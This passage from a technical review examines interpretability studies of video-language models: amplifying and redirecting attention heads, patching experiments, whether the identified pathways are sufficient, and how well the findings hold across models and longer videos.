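| 0–5 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| 5–10 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 63.8 |
| 10–15 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| 15–20 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
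| 20–25 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| 25–30 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 63.0 | 63.2 |

Of the 36 amplified scores, 12 are above the baseline, 8 equal it and 16 are below. The gain of 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL at 16 frames is three times the next largest, which is 0.8. (The paper prints a gain of 1.0 for the video-trained OneVision in layers 25–30, but the scores differ by 0.8.)

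In Qwen2.5-VL, all four scores from layers 20–30 are above the baseline. The image-trained OneVision never gains more than 0.2 points, and it loses between 0.4 and 1.0 in every window from layer 15 on. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across models and frame counts, and as confirmation that the mid-to-late layers are critical. The Qwen2.5-VL results fit that description, but the OneVision results contradict it. Perhaps a model without video training has no useful temporal heads to amplify.

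In the video-trained OneVision, the best window of layers to amplify changes with the number of frames. Amplification in layers 25–30 adds 0.8 points with 16 frames and nothing with 32, while in layers 20–25 it adds nothing with 16 frames and 0.4 points with 32. If particular heads related frames to each other, amplifying them should help at both frame counts.

### Whether a gain of 2.4 points could be chance

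All the scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. A gain of 2.4 points would then be 12 more correct answers.

How convincing that is depends on how many answers changed in total. If amplification changed exactly 12 answers, all from wrong to right, chance would very rarely produce that result. If it changed 30, with 21 improving and 9 getting worse, the evidence is weaker. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, at least 21 of 30 would be improvements about 2 percent of the time. The best of six independent windows would do that well about 12 percent of the time, and the best of all 36 combinations about half the time. Zhang and colleagues expected the gain in the mid-to-late layers, so it is fairer to count only three of the six windows, which lowers the figure for one model and frame count to about 6 percent.

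They also ran controls on Qwen2.5-VL:

| Heads amplified | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 74.6 |
| Random | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Chosen by video share and number of frames | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Chosen by video share and spread | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Chosen by number of frames and spread | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Chosen by all three | 75.2 | 75.5 |

Amplifying random heads lowered the score slightly, so the gain depends on which heads are amplified. Dropping any one of the three criteria also removed nearly all of the gain.

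But the full method scores 75.2 here, compared with 76.0 in the main results, which reduces its gain at 16 frames from 2.4 to 1.6 points. Only the biggest gain in the main results exceeds this 0.8-point difference. Some of these scores, such as 73.7, are impossible with 500 questions, so the controls may come from a different set of questions or an average of several runs.

A single score for random heads doesn't show how much the result varies with the draw. Twenty draws, each with the same number of heads from the same layers, would show whether 75.2 is unusual. The random heads should also have outputs about as large as those of the selected heads, because multiplying a large vector disturbs the model more than multiplying a small one by the same factor.

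Even a reliable gain would leave its cause unclear, because the factor multiplies everything a head writes. A head can pass the first threshold with only 10 percent of its attention on the video. Amplifying it then mostly amplifies what it takes from the text. Scaling only the part of the output that comes from video tokens would separate the two:

$$\tilde o = \sum_{j\in\text{text}}A_jv_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in\text{video}}A_jv_j$$

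A corrected answer doesn't always reflect better understanding, as one published example shows. The question was which way the camera moves relative to an aircraft carrier. The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL chose "clockwise", and the amplified model chose the right option, "counterclockwise". But its explanation described the carrier, rather than the camera, as moving counterclockwise.

### Redirecting heads to another part of the image

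Researchers can also force a head's attention onto a chosen target, which tests the pattern in the map much more directly than amplification does. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) did this with still images of comic strips, each with six panels in a row. The panels have an order, like the frames of a short video, but the vision encoder processes the whole strip as one image.

They asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded how much attention the last token gave to each panel. A head's gaze score is its average attention to the panel in question:

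$$\text{gaze score}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}$$

Here $A_{k,k}$ is the attention on panel $k$ when the prompt asks about panel $k$. A head that always attends evenly to all six panels scores at most one sixth, while a head that follows the question can approach 1. So a high score requires attention that moves with the question, and the diffuse attention that can count as "temporal" in *CircuitProbe* scores low.

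The top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads lie mostly in layers 20–28 of 36. When the model described a strip freely, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. Gandikota and Bau then chose a panel, forced these heads to attend to it, and asked a general question about the strip. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer described.

| Heads redirected | Answers that matched the chosen panel |
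|---|---|
| Top 100 by gaze score | 83.1% |
| 100 with unusually high attention to the image | 69.0% |
| 100 with spatially concentrated attention | 60.2% |
| 100 random others from layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 | 0.9% |

The test used 500 strips with six targets each, or 3,000 cases, so chance can't explain a gap this large. Results ranged from 64.7 to 83.1 percent across five wordings of the question. The control result depends on how the random heads are chosen. It rose from 14.6 to 38.6 percent when Gandikota and Bau drew them from all heads with below-median gaze scores.

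The second and third rows use selection methods from earlier work, which rank heads by how much or how narrowly they attend to the image. With only ten heads selected, these methods reached 10.0 and 24.3 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for the gaze score. Whether a head's attention changes with the question is evidently a better guide to its influence than a fixed property of that attention. All three measures in *CircuitProbe* are fixed properties.

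The intervention is drastic. It adds a number $\delta$ to the attention scores of the chosen panel and subtracts it from those of the other panels. Gandikota and Bau add nothing to the scores of the text tokens, but the softmax still takes weight away from them. The chosen panel's new weight is

$$A'_{\text{panel}}=\frac{e^{\delta}A_{\text{panel}}}{e^{\delta}A_{\text{panel}}+A_{\text{text}}+e^{-\delta}A_{\text{other}}}$$

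If a head gave 0.02 to the panel, 0.90 to the text and 0.08 to the other panels, a $\delta$ of 10 raises the panel's weight to 0.998, so the head practically stops attending to the text. That probably explains why redirecting all heads produced gibberish, since no head could then attend to the prompt. Subtracting $\delta$ from the other panels without adding it to the chosen one would redirect attention among the panels and still let the head attend to the text.

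The effect is weaker in some models, including LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from which Kim and colleagues' main video model was derived. Redirecting the top heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B succeeded in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 26.7 percent for random heads. In Qwen2-VL-7B, redirecting the top heads succeeded in 66.2 percent of cases. Gandikota and Bau suggest that such heads develop only when the vision encoder is trained together with the language model. Kim and colleagues kept the encoder fixed during video training, so if this hypothesis is right, their model may lack comparable heads.

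### Controlling an answer without being necessary for it

Redirecting attention shows that certain heads can control an answer, but not that the answer normally depends on them. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates this using strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

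They searched for heads by patching instead of by attention. They copied one head's query from a run about one panel into a run about another, and ranked the heads by how far the answer moved towards the letter in the first run's panel. Copying the queries of the top 32 heads moved the answer in 74.0 percent of cases. Using the earlier study's top 100 heads, which were chosen by attention, moved it in only 64.2 percent, even though they include 23 of the 32.

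Yet when the researchers stopped the 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter 88.2 percent of the time. Text tokens between the word "star" and the end of the prompt had also picked up the letter, and the model could get its answer from them. Accuracy fell to 2.6 percent only when the researchers blocked both routes. The study needed both kinds of intervention, because redirecting the heads would not have revealed the second route, and blocking them alone would have made them seem unimportant.

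Gandikota and colleagues also avoided choosing the best result after the fact. They ranked the heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to include, and reported results on 500 more. Random controls with the same number of heads from the same layers moved the answer in 0.0 percent of cases.

Names such as "gaze head" or "temporal head" describe a head's role in one task, but the same head can have other roles. In the same study, 16 heads matched the requested shape to its panel. When the model had to list several letters, largely the same heads linked each letter it had just written to the panel it came from, and the model used this link to find where to continue. Testing only single-letter questions would have missed this second role. The search for gaze heads also found a partly different set when the task was to name a shape or a drawn object instead of reading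 a letter.

Video researchers could use the same approach to test the map for "begins". TVBench asks how many objects are moving when a video begins, and in some clips the number should differ at the end. In those clips, they could find the heads through which "begins" attends to the first frames and redirect them to the last frames. If the answer changed to the number of objects moving at the end, the attention would be selecting the frames the model uses to answer, as it appears to in the map. If the answer stayed the same, they would still need to block those heads and the other text tokens together before ruling the heads out.

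## Testing whether the pathways found are enough to explain the answers

A knockout can show that an answer needs a connection. To explain the answer, researchers also have to show that the connections they name are enough to produce it, and that the explanation holds for new questions. To test whether their pathways are enough, Kim and colleagues blocked all attention outside them. The models scored almost as well as before.

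### What an explanation has to pass

The usual standards come from work on text models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It found a circuit of 26 attention heads that works in three main steps. Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry that information to the final position, where it reduces attention to "John". A third group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

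An explanation of this kind should meet five requirements:

1. Necessity: the behaviour breaks down when researchers remove the named parts.
2. Sufficiency: the behaviour survives when they remove everything else.
3. Completeness: the explanation includes every part the model uses for the task.
4. Minimality: it includes no part the model could do without.
5. Prediction: it correctly predicts how the model will respond to new inputs, including its errors.

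Wang and colleagues call sufficiency "faithfulness" and measure it as $|F(M)-F(C)|$. $F(M)$ is the average difference between the scores of the right and the wrong name in the full model, and $F(C)$ is the same difference with only the circuit active. $F(M)$ is 3.56 and the two differ by 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87 percent of the full model's performance.

Sufficiency doesn't guarantee completeness. If a model has two identical circuits and either can do the job alone, an explanation that names only one of them is sufficient but misses half of the mechanism. To find such omissions, researchers can remove the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and compare the results:

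$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

This gap should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. If $K$ is the whole named circuit, the first term measures an empty circuit, while the full model without $K$ still works through the unnamed circuit.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name, the score difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing parts of it showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit also failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search for the most revealing sets $K$ found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score difference.

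The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should mislead it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats "Mary". The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent normally. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

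### Keeping only the pathways

For video, Kim and colleagues chose the pathways using the jacket task. They kept a connection open in a block of five layers if knocking it out there had lowered the probability of the answer by more than 5 percent on average. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, this left three connections open:

- between frames in layers 6–15
- from the video to the question tokens in layers 6–20
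- from the question tokens to the last token in layers 16–25

They blocked the last token's attention to the video and to itself in every layer. After layer 20, they also stopped the video tokens from attending to anything, and after layer 25 they did the same to the question tokens. In layers 1–15, the last token can then presumably attend only to the system instructions. Anyone repeating the test has to leave at least one position open, because the softmax is undefined if every score is $-\infty$.

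The random control blocks the same number of connections, chosen without regard to the pathways. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Connections left open | TVBench: all attention | TVBench: pathways only | TVBench: random | TOMATO: all attention | TOMATO: pathways only | TOMATO: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT | 42% | 51.5 | 51.2 | 40.1 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 23.1 |
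| LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT | 44% (printed as 37%) | 55.1 | 54.6 | 41.5 | 27.2 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT | 40% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2 | 57.2 | 22.2 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 13.9 |

Chance accuracy on TVBench averages 33.3 percent. The 7B model keeps 98 percent of its above-chance accuracy when it uses only the pathways, but only 37 percent under random blocking.

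This result is stronger evidence than any single knockout because the test blocks many alternative routes at once. When blocking only the connection from the video to the last token has little effect, that could be because the question tokens carry the information instead. Here that connection is blocked in every layer, along with all the early and late connections, and the model still answers about as well.

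The share of connections blocked makes the test look more demanding than it is. Of the 14.9 million connections blocked in the 7B model, about 12.8 million join video tokens from different frames in the 22 layers outside the range 6–15. Kim and colleagues had already found that blocking these connections in layers 17–32 lowered performance by at most 1.7 points. The connections that involve text are a small part of the total, but blocking them tests more of the proposed route.

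### Problems with the benchmark and the control

The jacket task is one of TVBench's ten tasks, so Kim and colleagues chose the layers partly on the same benchmark they used for the test. This is probably a minor problem, because they made only a few yes-or-no choices about blocks of five layers, which left little room to fit the quirks of particular questions. Leaving the jacket task out of the TVBench score would remove most of the doubt.

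TOMATO wasn't used to choose the pathways, so it's a cleaner test, but it's less likely to show a difference. Even random blocking lowers the 13B model's score by only 3.4 points on TOMATO, compared with 13.6 on TVBench. When a model already scores poorly, blocking can't lower its score much.

The figures for the 13B model are also inconsistent. The paper reports 14.3 million open connections out of 32.2 million, which is 44 percent, but gives the percentage as 37. The count could be the error, because 37 percent would be 11.9 million, closer to the 10.8 million for the 7B model, whose listed layer ranges are almost the same. Anyone repeating the test would need to recount the open connections, because the random control has to match the correct number.

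Random blocking seems to break VideoLLaMA3-7B altogether. The blocked model scores 22.2 percent on TVBench, 11 points below chance, so it isn't simply guessing among the options. It would get about that score if it gave unusable replies to a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. Random blocking removes a smaller share of connections from this model than from the others but does the most damage, possibly because it cuts attention to a few positions that many heads depend on, whatever the question.

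If so, the 35-point gap between pathways and random blocking in this model is weak evidence that the right pathways stayed open, because almost any orderly choice of connections might do better than a block that stops the model from replying properly.

In the other three models, random blocking leaves 34 to 38 percent of above-chance accuracy on TVBench, so the comparison is more useful. But random blocking still cuts many of the few connections between the words of the question and from the question to the last token, and the answer has to pass through these. The damage may therefore come from cutting text connections rather than from cutting attention between frames in the wrong layers.

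A better control would keep the same kinds of connection open but move them to other layers. For example, researchers could allow attention between frames in layers 16–25 instead of 6–15 and leave everything else unchanged. The number of open connections would be the same, so a large drop in performance would show that the choice of layers matters.

### Equal scores and equal answers

On TVBench's 2,654 questions, the 7B model's drop from 51.5 to 51.2 percent is a net loss of about 8 correct answers. The restricted model could have lost 8 and gained none, or lost 300 and gained 292. In the second case, the pathways would not explain the original model's answers, because the restricted model would answer many questions differently despite its similar score.

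With only the pathways left in place, VideoLLaMA3-7B scored 2.0 points higher on TVBench, which is about 53 more correct answers. Kim and colleagues count this as retained performance. Under Wang and colleagues' measure, a gain is as much a difference from the full model as a loss is, because an explanation should also reproduce the model's mistakes. If removing the other connections corrected 53 or more wrong answers, those connections had contributed to the answers and belong in the explanation.

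Reporting how often the restricted and full models choose the same option, separately for right and wrong answers, would settle this. Comparing the difference between the options' scores in each model would be more sensitive, since two models can both choose "Wear jacket" with very different confidence.

The test also doesn't establish whether the pathways are complete or minimal. To test completeness, researchers could block attention between frames in layers 6–15 twice, once in the full model and once in the model restricted to the pathways. If accuracy fell much further in the restricted model, the full model would have a backup outside the pathways. To test minimality, they would have to keep removing parts of the pathways to see which parts the model doesn't need. The pathways are probably far from minimal, because Kim and colleagues keep whole frames connected, while Shi and colleagues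 found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly changed its answers when each video token could attend to only a small area of the earlier frames.

### How the method of removal changes the result

Even a carefully measured sufficiency score depends on how researchers disable the other parts of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-evaluated the GPT-2 circuit with small changes in method. The original score was 87 percent, but other reasonable versions gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. For example, removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the typical score to well over 100 percent.

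The scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The average score also depended on the order of the calculation. Suppose the right name leads by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3.0 and 1.0 in the circuit. Averaging the leads before calculating the percentage gives a score of 89 percent, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138 percent.

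Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know exactly to show how the removal method affects the result. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of that length. Replacing its signal with zeros breaks the model, so the connection appears to belong to the circuit. It appears not to belong when its signal is replaced with the one from another input, because the output doesn't change. Both results are correct, but for different tasks, since only the first task includes working out the positions.

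Attention knockout is closer to the first method. When it blocks a later frame from attending to an earlier one, it removes information about the sleeve and also anything that would be the same in every clip. To find only the connections that carry information about whether the jacket is going on or coming off, researchers could replace the signals outside the pathways instead of blocking them. They would run the original clip through the pathways and give all the other connections the keys and values from the reversed clip. If the model still answered "Wear jacket", the other connections would carry nothing about the direction of the movement that could change the answer. If it switched to "Take off jacket", the pathways would be sufficient only when the rest of the model carries no conflicting information.

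The scoring method also matters. In *From Vision to Language*, Qwen2.5-VL answered 77 percent of questions about the order of events correctly when it replied with a letter, but only 43 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two full descriptions. An explanation of one kind of answer may therefore not apply to the other, even for the same clips and descriptions.

### Whether only one explanation fits

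More than one explanation may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate circuit for simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Larger models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested all subsets of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups that could produce the answer were common when the model's confidence was low and less common when it was high. Video models that score 27 to 56 percent on these benchmarks probably have low confidence on many questions, so alternative pathways may be common in them too. If the pathways found were still sufficient when tested on only the most confident answers,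 that would be stronger evidence that they are the ones the model uses. The paper also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

Researchers also disagree about how much it matters if two circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence of redundancy, including parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the answer, so two different circuits might be samples of one mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the circuits produced by different defensible analyses and found that they weren't functionally interchangeable.

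Kim and colleagues' pathways are so broad that a slightly different analysis would probably find much the same layers. It is less certain which attention heads within those layers are involved, because many different sets of heads could produce the answers.

### Wrong answers on the same route

Kim and colleagues traced wrong answers on the jacket and moving-direction tasks and found that the flow of information from the video to the text and on to the last token looked much the same as for correct answers. But blocking attention between frames made some wrong answers less probable and others more probable.

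The researchers attribute the first pattern to a misleading comparison of frames and the second to static cues, such as a posture or an object that suggests the wrong action. They conclude that the errors arise early, while the model is building its representation of the video, and that the later steps work normally.

The evidence is weaker for the two causes than for the two patterns. Any knockout will raise some probabilities and lower others, so it's always possible to sort the questions into two such groups. Splitting the correctly answered questions the same way would show whether the pattern is specific to errors. The second group could also include questions on which the model is biased toward one option. To identify static cues, researchers could test the model with a single frame and, separately, with no video. A static cue should produce the same wrong answer from the single frame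 but not from the text alone.

The similar later curves don't prove that the later steps work normally either. A knockout measures how much an answer depends on a connection, but not whether the information stays accurate on the way. The video tokens might correctly represent a jacket being put on while the question tokens extract the wrong direction. Blocking the connection would then lower the wrong answer's probability in the same layers as if the video tokens themselves had been wrong. The *ORDO* study found such a case in Qwen3.5-9B, whose answers about changes of speed were close to chance although its video tokens contained the information.

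Other studies from 2026 place the fault at still other stages:

- *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) examined video encoders that process several frames together. A classifier could tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards from the encoder's early layers, but its accuracy dropped towards chance in the late ones. The information may thus be hard to recover before the language model begins. This can't explain errors in LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, whose encoder never compares frames.
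- *Before It Fades* (2026) looked at cases where reversing a clip should change the answer but didn't. The effect of frame order on the model's internal states peaked at a certain depth and then faded. Strengthening it improved temporal reasoning in three models, with a negligible effect on other questions.
- Du, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, asked models for the start and end times of an event. While the models processed the question, certain heads attended mostly to the right part of the video. While they wrote the times, attention moved to more eye-catching but irrelevant parts.

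These accounts can all be true, since the models and tasks differ. The jacket question needs only one answer token, so an error that develops while the model writes a series of numbers wouldn't occur there. To locate an error in a particular model, researchers could train a classifier to identify direction from the video tokens of correctly answered clips, then apply it to the clips the model got wrong. If it still identified the correct direction, the error would have arisen later.

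Right and wrong answers unsurprisingly take the same route, since the attention mask and the order of the tokens leave few ways for visual information to reach the answer. So the pathway explains how the evidence for "Wear jacket" or "Take off jacket" reaches the output, but not why one option has more evidence than the other.

The model may even use two different methods within the shared route. On some clips, it might compare the sleeves across frames, and on others it might rely on the person's posture in one frame. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a single faithful circuit can combine distinct mechanisms, and proposes grouping similar examples before looking for a circuit. For the jacket task, a useful first step would be to separate the clips on which reversal changes the model's answer from those on which it doesn't. If only the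 first group depended on attention between frames, the average curve would combine clips on which the model compares frames with clips on which it doesn't.

### From a pathway to a circuit

A pathway such as "between frames in layers 6–15" covers about 5.8 million pairs of positions and every head in ten layers. Identifying it shows where frames exchange information, but not what the later frame takes from the earlier one or what the model does with it. A description of the circuit for the jacket question would have to include each step. For example, one group of heads might match an arm to the same arm in an earlier frame, another might record that cloth now covers it, and others might then compare this change with the word "Wear".

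Only an explanation of what the model computes along the pathway leads to specific predictions. If the model matches arms across frames, it should make a mistake when the video cuts halfway through to another person in a similar jacket. Knowing only the pathway gives no reason to expect that error. Wang and colleagues could predict GPT-2's errors because they had described what its attention heads compute, although their account doesn't explain the feed-forward layers.

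*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses still images with coloured squares to show how researchers can identify what information passes along a pathway. It copies the last token's state from a run on image A into a run on image B. Suppose the correct answer is the third square, yellow, in image A and the first square, red, in image B. If the copied state holds the colour, the model should answer "yellow" for image B. If it holds only the position, the model should name the colour of image B's third square, perhaps blue. Copying the state in layers 20–22 transferred the position, and copying it in later layers transferred the colour, so the last token holds the correct square's position before it holds the colour.

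Several studies from 2026 partly test whether the pathways found in video models are enough to explain their answers. *Lost in Adaptation* (2026) weakened the attention output of selected layers. In LongVA-7B, reducing it to 40 percent lowered the reasoning score by 35.1 percent but the other scores by only 2.7 percent. In InternVL3-8B, removing it completely lowered the reasoning score by 58.2 percent and the others by 35.2 percent, so the effect was much less specific to reasoning. These results link certain layers to reasoning questions, but they don't identify the computation those layers perform.

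Du and colleagues blocked the question's attention to the video in one head at a time in MiMo-VL, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, and measured how much worse each model located events. Only a few heads had a large effect. The researchers then used these heads' attention to select part of the video and asked the model again about that part alone. This improved the average overlap between the predicted and the true interval by up to 3.5 percentage points. Part of the gain could come from the shorter clip, so it would help to compare these clips with ones selected using randomly chosen heads. Blocking one head at a time can also miss important heads if other heads take over when they are blocked, as happens in GPT-2.

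Kang and colleagues found "temporal IDs" in LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. These are components of a model's states that indicate when something happens in the video. The researchers also used them to steer LLaVA-Video's judgments. This comes closer to identifying a computation because it finds a variable that the researchers can change, but it doesn't yet show which heads compute that variable from the frames.

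The heads may locate an event while the temporal IDs record its time, but the two teams studied different models. If researchers found both in one model, they could block the heads and check whether the temporal IDs disappear from the text tokens. They could then restore only the IDs. If the right answer returned, the experiment would link particular heads to the information they supply, and that information to the model's answer.

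## Checking whether a result holds in other models and longer videos

A finding about one video model could carry over to another in several senses:

1. The same stages occur in the same order.
2. The stages occur at the same relative depth.
3. The same attention heads do the work.
4. Those heads compute the same thing.

Nearly all the evidence across video models concerns the order of the stages and the depth at which they occur. Individual heads are hard to compare because head 5 of layer 12 in one model has no counterpart in an unrelated model. Researchers must define a head by what it does and search for it in each model. Kang and colleagues came closest to showing a shared computation when they found "temporal IDs" in three models, but these show what a state represents, not how the model computes it.

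Part of the order in which video information moves between tokens is also guaranteed. If the last token gets this information from the question tokens, they must have received it earlier, so finding this order in another model adds little. Finding that frames exchange information before the text tokens take it up is more informative, because the text tokens could have taken information from each frame separately first.

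### Layer ranges in four models

Kim and colleagues measured the three stages on the jacket task in four models. The table gives the layers where blocking a connection lowered the probability of the answer by more than 5 percent, with their share of the model's depth in brackets. (The depth of Mini-InternVL is that of its language model, Phi-3-mini.)

| Model | Layers | Between frames | Video to question | Question to last token |
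|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT | 32 | 6–15 (19–47%) | 6–20 (19–63%) | 16–25 (50–78%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT | 40 | 6–15 (15–38%) | 6–20 (15–50%) | 16–30 (40–75%) |
| Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT | 32 | 6–15 (19–47%) | 6–20 (19–63%) | 11–30 (34–94%) |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 28 | 1–15 (4–54%) | 6–20 (21–71%) | 21–28 (75–100%) |

The 5 percent threshold makes some of these ranges look more different than they are. The last stage starts at layer 11 in Mini-InternVL and layer 16 in the two LLaVA models. But the drops in layers 11–15 are 5.9 percent in Mini-InternVL and 4.5 and 4.6 percent in the LLaVA models, so a difference of less than 1.5 points moves the start by five layers.

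Blocking the question's access to the video lowered the probability most in layers 11–15 in all four models, by between 18.5 and 35.0 percent. In the 13B model, the drop was 29.1 percent in layers 11–15 and only 9.2 percent in layers 16–20. If relative depth determined where this stage occurs, that model's largest effect should be at about layers 14–19, split between the two groups. The 7B and 13B models have the same design and training data, so for this pair the layer number predicts the stage's position better than relative depth does. Repeating the test in single-layer steps would show whether this result comes from the grouping.

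### The exception, VideoLLaMA3-7B

Blocking attention between frames in layers 1–5 caused a drop of 65.1 percent in VideoLLaMA3-7B, but only 4.2 percent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT. Blocking it in layers 11–15 caused a smaller drop of 14.9 percent in VideoLLaMA3-7B.

If these figures are averages over nine-layer windows centred on the listed layers, the windows for layers 11–15 exclude at least the first six layers. In that case, the most important connections are probably in those first six layers.

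Kim and colleagues used this model as released, but trained the other three themselves on the same data. Agreement among those three may partly reflect their shared training. The exception has a different encoder, language model and training history, so the comparison can't show which of these explains its different result.

The language model alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Shi and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model comes from the same family. They used narrower windows and different questions, but those differences would have to matter a great deal to hide an effect of 65 percent.

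Kim and colleagues also plotted no image-trained counterpart for VideoLLaMA3-7B, so their claim that video training makes models depend on exchange between frames rests on the three models they trained.

### How many independent tests there are

Gou and colleagues also test LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-Video, all with about 7 billion parameters. Their 2025 paper gives the size of a fifth, larger model as 34 billion parameters in one passage and 32 billion in another. Anyone who cites the larger model's results as evidence about scale should check which model was used.

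There are fewer independent tests than models, because some of the models share components. According to *WIRE* (2026), which compares several open video models, LLaVA-Video extends LLaVA-OneVision, and both contain a Qwen2 language model. Kim and colleagues' 7B and 13B models use the same vision encoder and language models from the same family.

*CircuitProbe* (Zhang et al.) covers image- and video-trained versions of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, along with Qwen2.5-VL, and lists its narrow range of model families as a limitation. Four groups have now used LLaVA-OneVision, so it is the best model for checking one group's result against another's.

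| Finding | Groups that support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The text needs little from the video in late layers | Kim and colleagues; Gou and colleagues | Short answers only |
| Exchange between frames matters little in late layers | Kim and colleagues; Gou and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | Small numbers of frames |
| Frames exchange information before the text takes most of it up | Kim and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | The stages overlap |
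| Answer options take in much of the video information | Kim and colleagues; *From Vision to Language* | Less regular for questions about time |
| The answer needs little direct access to the video | Kim and colleagues; *From Vision to Language* | Multiple-choice prompts; both used knockout |
| The named pathways alone preserve accuracy | Kim and colleagues | One group |
| Amplifying selected "temporal" heads helps | Zhang and colleagues | One group, with mixed results |

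How much accuracy depends on exchange between frames is missing from the table because the groups disagree about it.

### Where the models stop agreeing

The finding about answer options is less certain for questions about time, which matter most for video. In *From Vision to Language*, the two models gave different results on questions about the order of events.

In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking either option from the video lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 6.5 points, while blocking the instruction lowered it by 1.5 points. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking the instruction lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, while blocking either option reduced it by less than 1 point. So even with identical questions, the two models seem to take up video information in different parts of the prompt.

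That difference is hard to interpret because LLaVA-OneVision chose the correct description only 44 percent of the time with the video and 38 percent without it, both below chance. Blocking the instruction and both options together lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, more than the video had added, so the block must have done more than remove helpful evidence.

The language of the prompt may also matter. Testa and colleagues repeated the analysis on English translations of 200 of the Italian items from each type. The main patterns held, but the results for temporal questions varied less from layer to layer.

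The layer at which the answer emerges also varies between studies. Using the logit lens, Testa and colleagues found that on spatial and causal questions, the two models increasingly favoured the correct description from about layer 22 of 28, though Qwen2.5-VL shifted slightly earlier. Layer 22 is at 79 percent of the depth, compared with 63 percent for the rise at layer 20 in Kim and colleagues' 7B model. But Testa and colleagues scored whole sentences, whereas Kim and colleagues scored one token, so the actual difference between the models may be smaller.

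### Longer videos

Kim and colleagues repeated their knockouts on LongVideoBench, a benchmark of questions about long videos, using VideoLLaMA3-7B with 8 and then 24 frames. The questions covered events involving a named object, the order in which objects appear, and tracking an object across scenes. At both frame counts, the important layers were similar to those for short clips.

Going from 8 to 24 frames raises the number of token pairs between frames from 0.58 million to 5.7 million per layer. The layers stay roughly the same despite this tenfold increase, which is good evidence that their position doesn't depend closely on the number of frames, at least in this model and up to 24 frames.

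Blocking attention between frames, or from the question to the video, had smaller effects on long videos than on short clips. The researchers suggest that this is because long videos contain many uninformative frames and because the questions describe more of the scene, which gives the model more information. Testing the model on the questions alone would help check the second explanation. If it can answer many of them without the video, the weak effects are unsurprising.

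A test of the restricted pathways on LongVideoBench used a different model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, and 8 frames. Accuracy fell from 46.1 to 45.5 percent when the model kept only 42 percent of its attention connections. One of the three task scores rose from 52.9 to 54.0, while the other two fell from 40.9 to 39.4 and from 44.4 to 43.2.

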